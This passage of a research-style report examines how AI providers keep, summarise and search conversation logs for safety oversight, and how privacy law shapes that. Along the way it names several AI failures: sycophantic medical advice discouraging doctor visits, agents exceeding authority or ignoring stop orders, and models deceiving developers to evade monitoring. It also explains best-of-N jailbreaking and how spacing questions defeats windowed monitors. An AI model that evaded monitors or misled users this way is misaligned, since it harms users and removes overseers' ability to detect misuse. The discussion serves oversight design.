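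The accuracy test covered only what the chats were about. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the 2024 paper never validated questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt. Investigating misbehaviour mostly requires questions of that kind. In the invented case, Clio would probably have grouped the chats under a title like "Explain skin symptoms", which would not suggest that the chatbot was talking people out of appointments. Dai and colleagues make the related point that Clio sorts all chats, whereas a person who complains has already judged that something went wrong.

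Clio has nevertheless revealed patterns that nobody could see in a single conversation. It found a large group of chats in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single chat broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. For safety work like this, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts and read flagged conversations. Staff use the summaries to decide where to look and the stored records to find out what happened. A provider that kept only the summaries could have noticed the suspicious group but not investigated it.

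Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. A minimum group size of 50, for example, would remove any behaviour with fewer than 50 examples in the batch.

### Asking new questions through summaries

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each used the system to study their own questions in about 250,000 conversations from April and May. They received only descriptions of groups of conversations, along with counts. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, which earlier research had suggested people mostly keep for themselves.

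The pilot shows that a provider can answer new questions about old conversations without letting the person asking read them. But Claude had to read the stored text to answer each question, so the method restricts who sees the text without reducing how much of it the provider keeps.

Because nobody checks the answers against the conversations, mistakes are hard to catch. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some that worked well there gave misleading results on real Claude conversations. Anthropic removed the answers to one of the Oxford questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude. Anthropic also warns that when asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a problem even if nothing went wrong. Such questions need a "nothing notable" option.

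Comparing summaries from different months is also unreliable. Two runs on the same conversations produce different groups, so a group may grow between January and June by chance. Each conversation goes into only one group, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and open-ended groups only for finding out what each category contains.

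The system also can't follow people over time, because each study draws its own random sample. Anthropic counts this as a protection, since nobody can combine several studies to identify a user. But it also rules out research on gradual changes, such as a user becoming isolated over five months.

### What others can recover from reduced records

Replacing a name with a code does not make a conversation anonymous. The isolated man's chats mention his sister, his football team and the date of a friend's birthday party, and a colleague might recognise him from these details. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

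Summaries can also leak private information. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a copy of Clio on their own computers, using invented medical chats mixed with real chats from WildChat. An attacker who planted conversations and already knew a few facts about a person could often learn that person's illness from the group descriptions. The model that checks descriptions for private information missed these leaks. Larger batches exposed fewer people, but still exposed some.

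Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort. It also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's data, and the team identified nobody. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover an attacker who plants conversations, and that wider outside access gives such attackers more opportunity and motive. Neither test establishes how likely a real attack is. A provider that never publishes its summaries faces less risk from outsiders, but even unpublished summaries need protection, because a model told to leave out personal details evidently does not do so reliably.

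### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on how well a language model follows instructions. The program adds random noise to its results so that nobody can tell from them whether any one conversation was in the data. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for every possible result:

probability with the conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it

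The same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. Including a conversation can change the probability of a result by at most about 4% at ε = 0.04, but can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1.

For a simple count, the usual noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 / ε, however large the count is. At ε = 0.1 that is about 14, which hardly affects a count of 3,000 but hides a rise from 4 cases to 12. Every further question about the same conversations uses up part of the total ε. If a provider sets a total of ε = 1 and divides it equally among 20 questions, the ε for each question is 0.05 and the standard deviation rises to about 28. If the provider uses the whole total on routine monthly reports, none is left for questions that arise later.

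*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private system, built at Google, that works much like Clio. The system adds noise when it forms groups, counts their members and picks keywords for each group. The model that writes the descriptions receives only the keywords. At the loosest privacy setting, the system produced about 3,700 groups and covered 72% of the topics found by a version without privacy protection. At the strictest, it produced about 300 groups and covered 8%.

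Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared. Small topics are the most likely to have been lost, since the system skips any group whose noisy count is too low. Readers might not notice the loss. When a language model compared pairs of summaries, it chose the private one as the better one 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because a description built from common keywords is shorter and clearer.

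Google has since applied the system to real use. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses...*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in roughly 800 groups, with a total ε of at most 0.04 and no group smaller than 50. They could describe what people commonly asked for, but the noise prevented precise comparisons of how users in different categories worded their requests.

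The guarantee in that study protects single conversations rather than people. For someone who contributed 150 conversations, the bound weakens to 150 × 0.04 = 6, which corresponds to a factor of e⁶, or about 400. Protecting a person's whole history at the original level would take far more noise. In tests by Annamalai and colleagues, Google's system resisted the attack much better than Clio, even at weak privacy settings, though at the weakest it still leaked some users' illnesses.

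Differential privacy also protects only the results that a provider releases. The original conversations must still exist when the program runs, and they are as sensitive and as attractive to thieves as before.

### Deleting in stages

A provider can combine these methods by keeping less data as records age. For example, it could keep all text for 60 days, a stratified sample and the suspected cases for a year, labels for three years, and totals indefinitely. Sixty days of text is enough to investigate a sudden fault, such as the flattery in April 2025. The sample covers harms that emerge more slowly, and the totals provide denominators for calculating rates.

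The year-old sample should have stronger protection than ordinary logs. The provider can replace account names with codes and store the list matching names to codes in a separate system, which only a few people can open and only for an approved investigation. Destroying the list would protect users better, but the provider could not then warn anyone whose conversation turned out to matter. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes another approach for business users, which keeps the text in cloud storage that the customer controls.

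When a signal appears, a deletion hold stops the process at every stage. It preserves the last 60 days of text and whatever the sample still holds from earlier. If the behaviour is still going on, those 60 days may contain every recent case. A hold can't restore text already deleted, so placing one early on a weak signal is more useful than waiting for a strong one. The provider can limit how much text it keeps by holding only the model versions and types of use under suspicion.

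The sample also makes the old labels more useful. Suppose reviewers read the sampled conversations about symptoms and find that 80% of the harmful replies had the label "no doctor mentioned", compared with 10% of the harmless ones. The company can then track how often that label appears across all conversations, including those whose text it has deleted. A change in the label's frequency would still need careful interpretation, because harmless replies vastly outnumber harmful ones.

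Staged deletion is a poor choice for small collections in which one case could be serious. If Anthropic had kept only the last 60 days of its hacking tests and a 1% sample of older ones, it would almost certainly have lost the incidents from January and April. The July review covered only 141,006 runs, none containing users' private conversations, so keeping them all took little storage and posed little privacy risk.

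### One question, nine months later

Suppose the dermatologist in the invented case had written in October instead of August. The company then first asks in October whether the January version talked people out of seeing a doctor more often than the previous version did, and whom it affected. The table assumes the service and stratified sample described above.

| Method | What remains in October | What the company can learn | What it can't learn |
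|---|---|---|---|
| Sample kept for a year | 500 conversations about symptoms from each day | How often each version did it, and in what words | Who most of the affected users were |
| Labels | A topic and a sycophancy score for every conversation | How many conversations concerned symptoms, and whether sycophancy scores rose | Whether the chatbot discouraged appointments |
| Group summaries | Titles such as "Explain skin symptoms", with rough sizes | That people asked about moles | What the chatbot replied |
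| Staged deletion | The sample, the labels, totals, and all text since August | How often each version did it, whether it still happens, and which accounts asked about symptoms that winter | Which of those accounts received a harmful reply |

Two months of the sample contain 30,000 conversations about symptoms from each version. At rates of 4 and 6 per 1,000, reviewers would expect about 120 cases before the update and 180 after it, a difference more than three times what chance would usually produce. Across the whole service, 6 per 1,000 means about 600 cases a day. With staged deletion, the company could also write to everyone who had asked about symptoms that winter, although only about 6 in every 1,000 of those conversations contained such a reply.

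The result depends on the behaviour being fairly common and on the company having sampled medical conversations heavily. Suppose instead that the question in October was about an agent, on a service of the same size, that deleted a file once in a million conversations, and that the company had replaced that version of the agent after two months. There would have been about 600 cases, but a sample of 1 in 2,000 conversations would have had only about a one in four chance of including any of them. Unless a classifier or a complaint had identified the cases at the time, the company could have found them reliably only by keeping the full text of every conversation.

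## Who holds the logs: the provider, the customer or nobody

Whether anyone still has the full text of a conversation nine months later depends largely on the contract that covered it. AI companies generally keep consumers' chats longer than those of business customers. Businesses mostly use an API, which lets their own software send prompts to a model and receive replies. The table shows how long the text is normally kept. Google's figures are from 2025.

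| Company | Consumer chats | Business use through an API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years if the user allows training | 30 days on the standard setting |
| Google | 18 months | 55 days |

Google's consumer users could change the 18-month retention period to 3 or 36 months, or turn automatic deletion off. If a human reviewer had read a chat, Google kept a copy for up to three years, detached from the user's account.

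OpenAI logs API prompts and responses, along with its classifiers' results, to detect abuse. Some API features also store their own copies. The feature for saved conversations, for example, keeps the text until the customer deletes it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists similar exceptions, including transcripts from agents that Anthropic hosts. Employers that use Anthropic's compliance interface can have records that go back much further, because transcripts of Claude sessions on employees' own computers are kept for six years by default.

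Retention periods for business customers also affect ordinary people. Someone who confides in a companionship app may be talking to a model that the app's developer uses through an API. In that case, the AI provider deletes the text after about a month, and the developer decides whether anyone keeps it longer.

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store the text, with some exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep the text of a flagged conversation for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. If no filter covered a behaviour, the provider has no text to search, and neither does anyone else unless the customer kept its own logs.

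### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic had completed an internal report by 2 April 2026 on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. On 9 June it began requiring at least 30 days' retention for its strongest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, on every platform that offered them. Under the terms in its *Covered Models*, customers could keep zero data retention for older models, but only in workspaces without access to the new ones.

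Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, 300 of them have a 95% chance of at least one success. The model refuses nearly all of them, and a program that checks requests can recognize them as one person's repeated attempts only if it has a record of the earlier ones.

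Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it acknowledged that the rule posed a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks".

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the retention requirement had prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models. Their objections, as Anthropic describes them, were mostly practical. A bank that lets another company store its data has to notify its own customers, change contracts, and check how that company protects the data. Laws or professional duties also often restrict who may see legal advice, unpublished financial information or reports of drug side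 effects, so an Anthropic employee who opened a flagged conversation might have no right to read it.

The policy's wording left it somewhat unclear when Anthropic's staff could read conversations. Under the June version, they could read one only if it had been flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing. The later *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of a permitted reason. It also exempts any flagged data from deletion after 30 days, whereas the June version exempted only data in a safety investigation. In both versions, only a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do.

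### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a system meant to find patterns across conversations without giving its staff access to them. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from an honest engineer, but together they may point to a planned attack.

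OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that keeps the text of each exchange either in storage that the customer controls or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys. An automated system reads related exchanges together and looks for misuse, or for an agent that oversteps its authority, such as by continuing after being told to stop. When it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can restrict the customer's access based on the information it receives. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can look up the conversation in its own records and choose whether to show it to OpenAI.

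OpenAI's software can still read the text despite the encryption. A model has to read a prompt to answer it, and the monitoring program has to read the stored text to judge it. Customers therefore rely on OpenAI to run only the agreed program and release only the agreed signal. This is a large improvement over a database that employees can open, but a weaker guarantee than customers might infer from the word "encrypted".

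OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September and publish a technical paper. Its API documentation now lists zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as an option for approved customers who set up their own storage. Under the same documentation, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention on particular models from particular customers, after notifying them in writing, and keep their text in encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm, it can also keep text that its classifiers flag and have people read it. The two companies therefore differed less than they appeared to in August, when Anthropic required retention and OpenAI promised to avoid it.

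### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, together with Claude Fable 5.1. It had designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. The customer can store the text of its conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated system scans a rolling window of this text, adding new conversations each day and dropping the oldest. It checks for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs that someone is using stolen login details.

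When the system finds something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case". The case contains no prompts or responses, and the customer's security team can load it into the software it already uses to track threats (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The team then reads the suspicious conversations and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*).

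| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the cloud company | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | With the customer, if it chooses this |
| Who controls the keys | The company storing the text, unless the customer opts to | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What software looks for | Misuse across many requests | Misuse and agents exceeding their authority | Serious misuse and agents exceeding their authority |
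| What the AI provider learns | Everything its reviewers may open | Category and severity of each alert | What the customer reports back |
| Who reads flagged text | Approved reviewers | The customer | The customer |

Customers can choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to employ people to work through the alerts. A large bank already has a security department for this, but a small medical practice probably doesn't. EFS customers also can't use Anthropic's hosted agents or send large batches of requests for later processing, so they have to run long agent tasks on their own systems and keep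 the logs themselves.

EFS was not ready when Anthropic announced it, so the company temporarily gave eligible customers ordinary zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. On Amazon's Bedrock service, this arrangement lasts until 31 December 2026 and covers only internal use, according to the text reposted in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. Other Bedrock customers had to let Amazon keep their text for human safety review. Ordinary zero data retention allows checks only on single requests, so for almost three months Anthropic was accepting, for some customers, the blind spot it had called essential to close. It may have judged that established banks were unlikely attackers, although their stolen login details were among its reasons for the rule.

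The public beta opened to eligible customers on 23 November. It covers Anthropic's own platform, the Amazon cloud version of that platform, Amazon Bedrock, and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry will come later. Amazon runs the monitoring on Bedrock, and Google runs it on the version of Claude that Google manages. In both cases, the text stays within that company's systems.

### What these systems would miss

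Both systems should be much better than single-request checks at catching an attack that unfolds over a few days. Pogorelec mentions an operation, which Anthropic documented in September, that targeted about 50 organisations. The operation used an AI agent that passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Individual requests in such an operation may look like routine computer maintenance.

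A patient attacker could still avoid detection by waiting between questions. If the window is 30 days, as in Anthropic's original rule, a question about the software weakness on 1 March and one about remote access on 5 April are never in the window together. A provider could reduce this problem for warning signs it already knows by keeping a label, such as "asked about a weakness in this software", after the text has left the window.

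Neither system seems designed for misbehaviour that builds up unnoticed in ordinary advice. Suppose a health insurer offers its members a symptom checker built on one of these models, and a new version begins to talk slightly more people out of seeing a doctor. Nobody is attacking anything and the model hasn't exceeded its permissions, so there is nothing to trigger an alert in the monitoring software, however long its window is.

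The insurer may still be better placed to investigate than the AI company was. It can keep the text for as long as its policy allows, and it also pays its members' medical bills, so it could check whether people whom the symptom checker had reassured about a mole later needed treatment for melanoma. When customers such as hospitals and insurers hold the logs instead of the provider, the same organisation has records of both the conversation and the illness, as Kaiser Permanente did for prescriptions and heart attacks.

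But one insurer may have too few conversations. Detecting a rise from 4 to 6 harmful replies per 1,000 takes about 19,500 conversations about symptoms with each version of the model. An insurer with 1,000 a month would need more than 19 months of each version, and the provider would have replaced both by then. Together, twenty insurers of that size would need only about a month of each version. An insurer working alone would also struggle to tell whether the fault lay in the model or in its own instructions to it. Other customers' results could help it find out.

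### Who can search across customers

Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic held much of the text itself and could have searched at least the most recent month of it for a newly named behaviour. With EFS, the text sits in many separate accounts. Anthropic's monitoring software can read it, so the company could in principle add a classifier to detect responses that discourage medical appointments. But access to the text is limited to automated safety monitoring, no Anthropic employee may read the results in context, and customers might reasonably object to a much broader search than they had agreed to. On Bedrock and Google's version of Claude, the cloud company would have to run the search. If a behaviour appears in models from several developers, nobody has access to all the relevant logs.

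OpenAI learns slightly more from Private Safety Processing, because it receives the category of each alert and can count alerts across its customers. It could see from the counts, for example, that attempts to steal passwords had doubled since the spring, but it could not detect a change in medical advice because no alert exists for that.

Different deletion dates also make a search harder. The Stack reports that customers under EFS store the data under their own retention policies. Suppose ten of the twenty insurers delete text after 30 days and the other ten after two years. The insurers that keep text longer are more cautious and also instruct the model to recommend a doctor whenever it is in doubt, so their symptom checkers discourage appointments in only 2 of every 1,000 conversations. The rate is 10 in 1,000 at the insurers that delete text after 30 days. If all twenty have the same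 number of conversations, the overall rate is 6 in 1,000.

Now suppose nothing changes between January and October, and investigators search all the surviving text in October. The January conversations come only from the cautious insurers and contain 2 harmful replies per 1,000, while the October conversations come from all twenty insurers and contain 6. The rate seems to have tripled, but only because the insurers with the worst results have deleted their January records. Investigators can avoid this mistake by comparing only the ten insurers that have records from both months, but then they learn nothing about the other ten.

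A deletion hold also takes longer to impose when customers have the logs. An AI company that stores the text can stop its own deletion program in a day. If 200 customers store it instead, the company must ask each one and wait for its legal department to reply, and some will refuse. A customer that fears its symptom checker harmed people has a reason to let the old records expire. The contract could set a minimum retention period for all customers in advance and require them to pause deletion on request.

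### How Sentinel searches data it does not hold

Drug regulators face the same difficulty, because they need health records that insurers and hospitals hold and don't want to hand over. In 2007, the US Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to build a system by 2012 that could monitor medicines using the records of 100 million people. In the resulting system, called Sentinel, the records stay with the organisations that hold them, and the FDA sends those organisations questions and gets back numbers.

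For this to work, every organisation must store its data in the same form. One insurer may write a patient's sex as "F" and another as "2", and their lists of dispensed drugs may have different columns. Each participating organisation therefore copies its data into a standard set of tables, called a common data model. One table lists the drugs dispensed to each patient, with the date, a drug code and the number of days the supply should last. Others cover diagnoses, procedures, visits and basic facts such as date of birth. A patient code links the tables within one organisation but has no meaning outside it.

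Another table records when each person joined and left the insurance plan. If someone starts a drug in March and leaves the plan in May, a heart attack in June won't appear in the insurer's records. The leaving date lets a researcher count only the time when the insurer would have seen a heart attack, instead of counting that person as healthy in June.

A coordinating centre in Boston turns the FDA's question into a program and sends it to the participating organisations. Each one runs the program on its own computers, checks the output, and returns summary tables of figures such as how many people started a drug, how many days they took it and how many had a stroke. The centre adds these together. When the numbers need checking, an organisation can look up some of the patients' medical charts, remove the names and send the relevant pages. The system passed its target of 100 million people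 while it was still a pilot. It can count someone more than once, because people who change insurer get a new code.

One of the pilot's best-known results concerned dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots. The FDA approved it in October 2010 as an alternative to warfarin, which doctors had prescribed for more than half a century. Both drugs can cause dangerous bleeding. Over the following year the FDA received many more reports of bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin. The difference looked alarming, but doctors already knew that warfarin caused bleeding, so few reported it, while a bleed on a new drug seemed worth reporting.

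The FDA therefore asked the participating organisations to count how many people who had newly started either drug were hospital patients with bleeding. For every 100,000 days of treatment, there were 1.6 cases of bleeding in the stomach or gut with dabigatran and 3.5 with warfarin. For bleeding inside the skull, the figures were 0.8 and 2.4. The earlier reports had wrongly suggested that bleeding was more common with dabigatran. The query revealed the error because it included the amount of treatment with each drug, which the reports lacked.

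However, this quick comparison did not adjust for differences between the patients who received each drug. In 2015, FDA researchers published a more careful study of about 134,000 older patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme. Dabigatran still caused much less bleeding inside the skull, but it caused 28% more serious bleeding in the gut. The first comparison had correctly eased fears about the drug overall, but its result for gut bleeding was wrong.

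### What an AI version would need

Complaints about a new chatbot version may be misleading in the same way as the early reports about dabigatran. A query sent to the twenty insurers could settle whether they are, without any conversations being transferred.

The insurers would first need a common format. At a minimum, it should have one row for each conversation, with the date, a code for the exact model and its settings, the topic, a user code, and a pointer to the text. A second table would list the agent's actions. The insurers would also need an equivalent of the table of joining and leaving dates, to show when each one was recording everything and what it deleted when. With this table, investigators would have noticed at once that ten insurers had no January records. Anthropic's trial version of an export in OpenTelemetry, a widely used format for records of what software does, provides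 some of the groundwork, but the insurers would still have to agree on what counts as a conversation about symptoms.

A query about chatbots is harder to send than one about drugs. Sentinel's program looks for diagnosis codes that a doctor or hospital has already entered. Nobody enters a code when a chatbot talks someone out of an appointment, so the query would have to contain a classifier and the case definition it applies. Every insurer would need to run the same version so that differences between classifiers aren't mistaken for differences between chatbots. The query could include a hundred test conversations with known answers to check whether the classifier works equally well on each insurer's data. Staff at each insurer would then read a random sample of the flagged conversations and report how many were real cases.

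The results need protection too. American health agencies often withhold counts below 11 because a small number can help identify a patient. At 1,000 conversations a month, each insurer would expect only 4 to 6 harmful replies, so a similar rule would remove every figure from the table.

The insurers can avoid this by revealing only their total. Suppose three of them have counts of 4, 7 and 5. The first adds a secret random number, say 812, to its count and passes on 816. The second adds 7 and passes on 823. The third adds 5 and returns 828 to the first, which subtracts 812 and announces a total of 16. The second insurer saw only 816, so it can't tell whether the first had 4 cases or 400. This simple version fails if the first and third insurers share the numbers they saw, because they can subtract 816 from 823 to get the second one's count. More elaborate methods protect against that.

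Someone also has to choose the questions and pay for the answers. Insurers take part in Sentinel under contracts that the FDA funds. An AI company could make participation a condition of access to its strongest models, as Anthropic did with the 30-day rule, and its monitoring software can already reach the text that customers store. But the company might be slow to ask questions whose answers could embarrass it, and it could not compare its models with a competitor's. A regulator or an independent research body could ask those questions and make those comparisons. Customers would need the right to inspect each query and refuse to run it, since a program that counts conversations about medical appointments could just as easily count those about a secret merger or a trade union.

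Even then, a network could search only the records its members had kept. The FDA's Sentinel queries work because insurers need a record of every prescription they pay for. A business with zero data retention and no logs of its own has no such need and would have nothing to query. The coordinating body would have to know how many conversations took place at such businesses, so that it did not treat missing records as evidence that no harm occurred. The AI provider could supply that number from its billing records.

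## What the law requires to be kept and to be deleted

China requires operators of online services to keep some logs for at least six months, and the European Union will require the same for certain AI systems from December 2027. But data-protection law requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it.

### What the EU AI Act requires in a log

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its most demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. Some requirements apply to the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and others to the deployer, which uses it professionally.

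*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people notice risks and major changes, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system.

The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the software searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result. Someone investigating a wrongful arrest could look up the image behind the match and the officer who confirmed it. But the logs needn't contain images that produced no match, so they may not show how often the software failed to recognise a person.

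For other systems, the required level of detail is debatable. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify log fields for an agent's tool calls, memory changes or delegated tasks. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is insufficient when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor supervision. For example, a log may show that a recruiter approved the AI's shortlist, but not whether they read any of the applications.

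ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging by AI systems, could settle some of this. It went out for a vote as a draft in 2025. The EU has been slow to get the standards it needs for the Act, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives that delay as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

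Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system and for at least six months, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 26 sets the same period for deployers. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

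Both duties cover only logs that the company controls. Suppose a software firm builds a hiring tool on another company's model, under zero data retention. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that the firm is then responsible for meeting the high-risk rules. The model's developer may keep nothing, but the firm still has to build a tool that can log, and whoever controls those logs has to keep them.

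An "appropriate" period could be much longer than six months. If a hiring tool slightly disadvantages older applicants, an employer with few vacancies might need two years of logs to notice. But six months is the only number in the rule, and companies may treat it as sufficient. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks companies' answers to compliance questionnaires. It judges retention by comparing the stated period with six months and was right every time in the paper's test, but that comparison doesn't show whether six months is appropriate. The program also treats logging only a sample of events as a failure. If that reading of the law is right, the sampling methods described earlier would be lawful for a high-risk system only once its full logs were old enough to delete.

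Pustozerova and colleagues object that six months may run out before anyone recognises a gradual attack, such as one that begins with a note planted in an agent's memory. They expect some companies to log more than the law requires, in their own interest. That seems likely when the company is the victim and wants to know how the attacker got in, but less likely when the victims are users, who could use old logs to sue the company.

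Article 18 sets a much longer retention period of ten years from when the provider puts the system on the market. It covers technical documentation, quality-management documents and the provider's declaration that the system meets EU rules, but not logs. In 2036 a regulator could still read how a company designed and tested a system it launched in 2028, but the system's logs from 2028 might have been deleted in 2029.

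### Monitoring and incident reports

Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers must also monitor high-risk systems after sale, collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's lifetime, including data from deployers where relevant. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan. A provider with only six months of logs could hardly show how performance changed over three years, so this duty may lead some companies to keep at least labels or totals for longer.

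If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, the provider must report it to the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, whether caused directly or indirectly. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a general deadline of 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

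These deadlines start when somebody notices, so they don't shorten the recognition delay. A company that learns in August of a death in January may have lawfully deleted the conversation in July and can still report the death on time. After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The article doesn't mention a deletion hold on logs, although authorities can demand access to the logs a provider still has.

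Pustozerova and colleagues also note that providers have to report an incident only if it has caused harm. If an attacker takes over an agent but nobody has been harmed yet, the provider doesn't have to report it, even though that may be the best time to save the records.

### When the rules apply

The Digital Omnibus postponed the logging rules but not the rules on monitoring and incidents. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

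| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Logging and record-keeping for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging and record-keeping for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring after sale and incident reports | 2 August 2026 |

This sequence means that a provider may have to explain an incident before it has any duty to record what happened. A company could also argue that it has no high-risk systems, and so nothing to report, until December 2027, because the rule that determines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act.

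If a system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the rules cover it only after a significant change to its design. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The exemption may matter little for AI products that change every few months, but companies and regulators can disagree about whether a new model or system prompt is a significant change.

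### Whether the Act covers ordinary chatbots

The Act classifies systems largely by purpose, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT has no single purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes triaging emergency patients but not ordinary conversations about a mole or loneliness. On that basis, the Act would not require logs for either the chatbot that talked people out of seeing a doctor or the one that kept the isolated man company.

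The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a broader view, counting a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A sentence in the terms of service excluding those uses is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers advertise their products for recruitment or legal research.

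If a general chatbot became high-risk because managers could use it to rank applicants, the logging duty might cover all its conversations, including those unrelated to hiring. But providers can avoid this by building in limits. For example, the European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026) cites an exclusion in the draft guidelines for chatbots with sufficient safeguards against influencing elections, such as clearly refusing to give voting advice. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

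A dedicated symptom checker is a clearer case, because it may be a medical device. If device law requires an outside body to assess it, the checker is high-risk and the logging rules apply from August 2028. The insurer that offered its members a symptom checker would then have to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models underneath chatbots, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice* explains that signatories keep documentation about each model for ten years, which again covers its design and not its use. Developers of the most powerful models also agree to track, document and report serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission considers it essential to collect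 the relevant information continuously, before an incident happens.

The Act also exempts research and testing before a system or model reaches the market, so the logging articles would not have required Anthropic to keep transcripts of hacking tests on unreleased models, even though its most thorough review depended on them.

### California, New York and Illinois

The main US state laws on advanced AI focus on catastrophes, so they require safety plans and incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include losing control of a model, if this results in injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer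 to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A chatbot that slightly increases the number of people who skip a medical appointment would not count as a critical incident.

SB 53 requires a developer that redacts part of a document it must publish to keep the full version for five years. The law has no equivalent rule for users' conversations.

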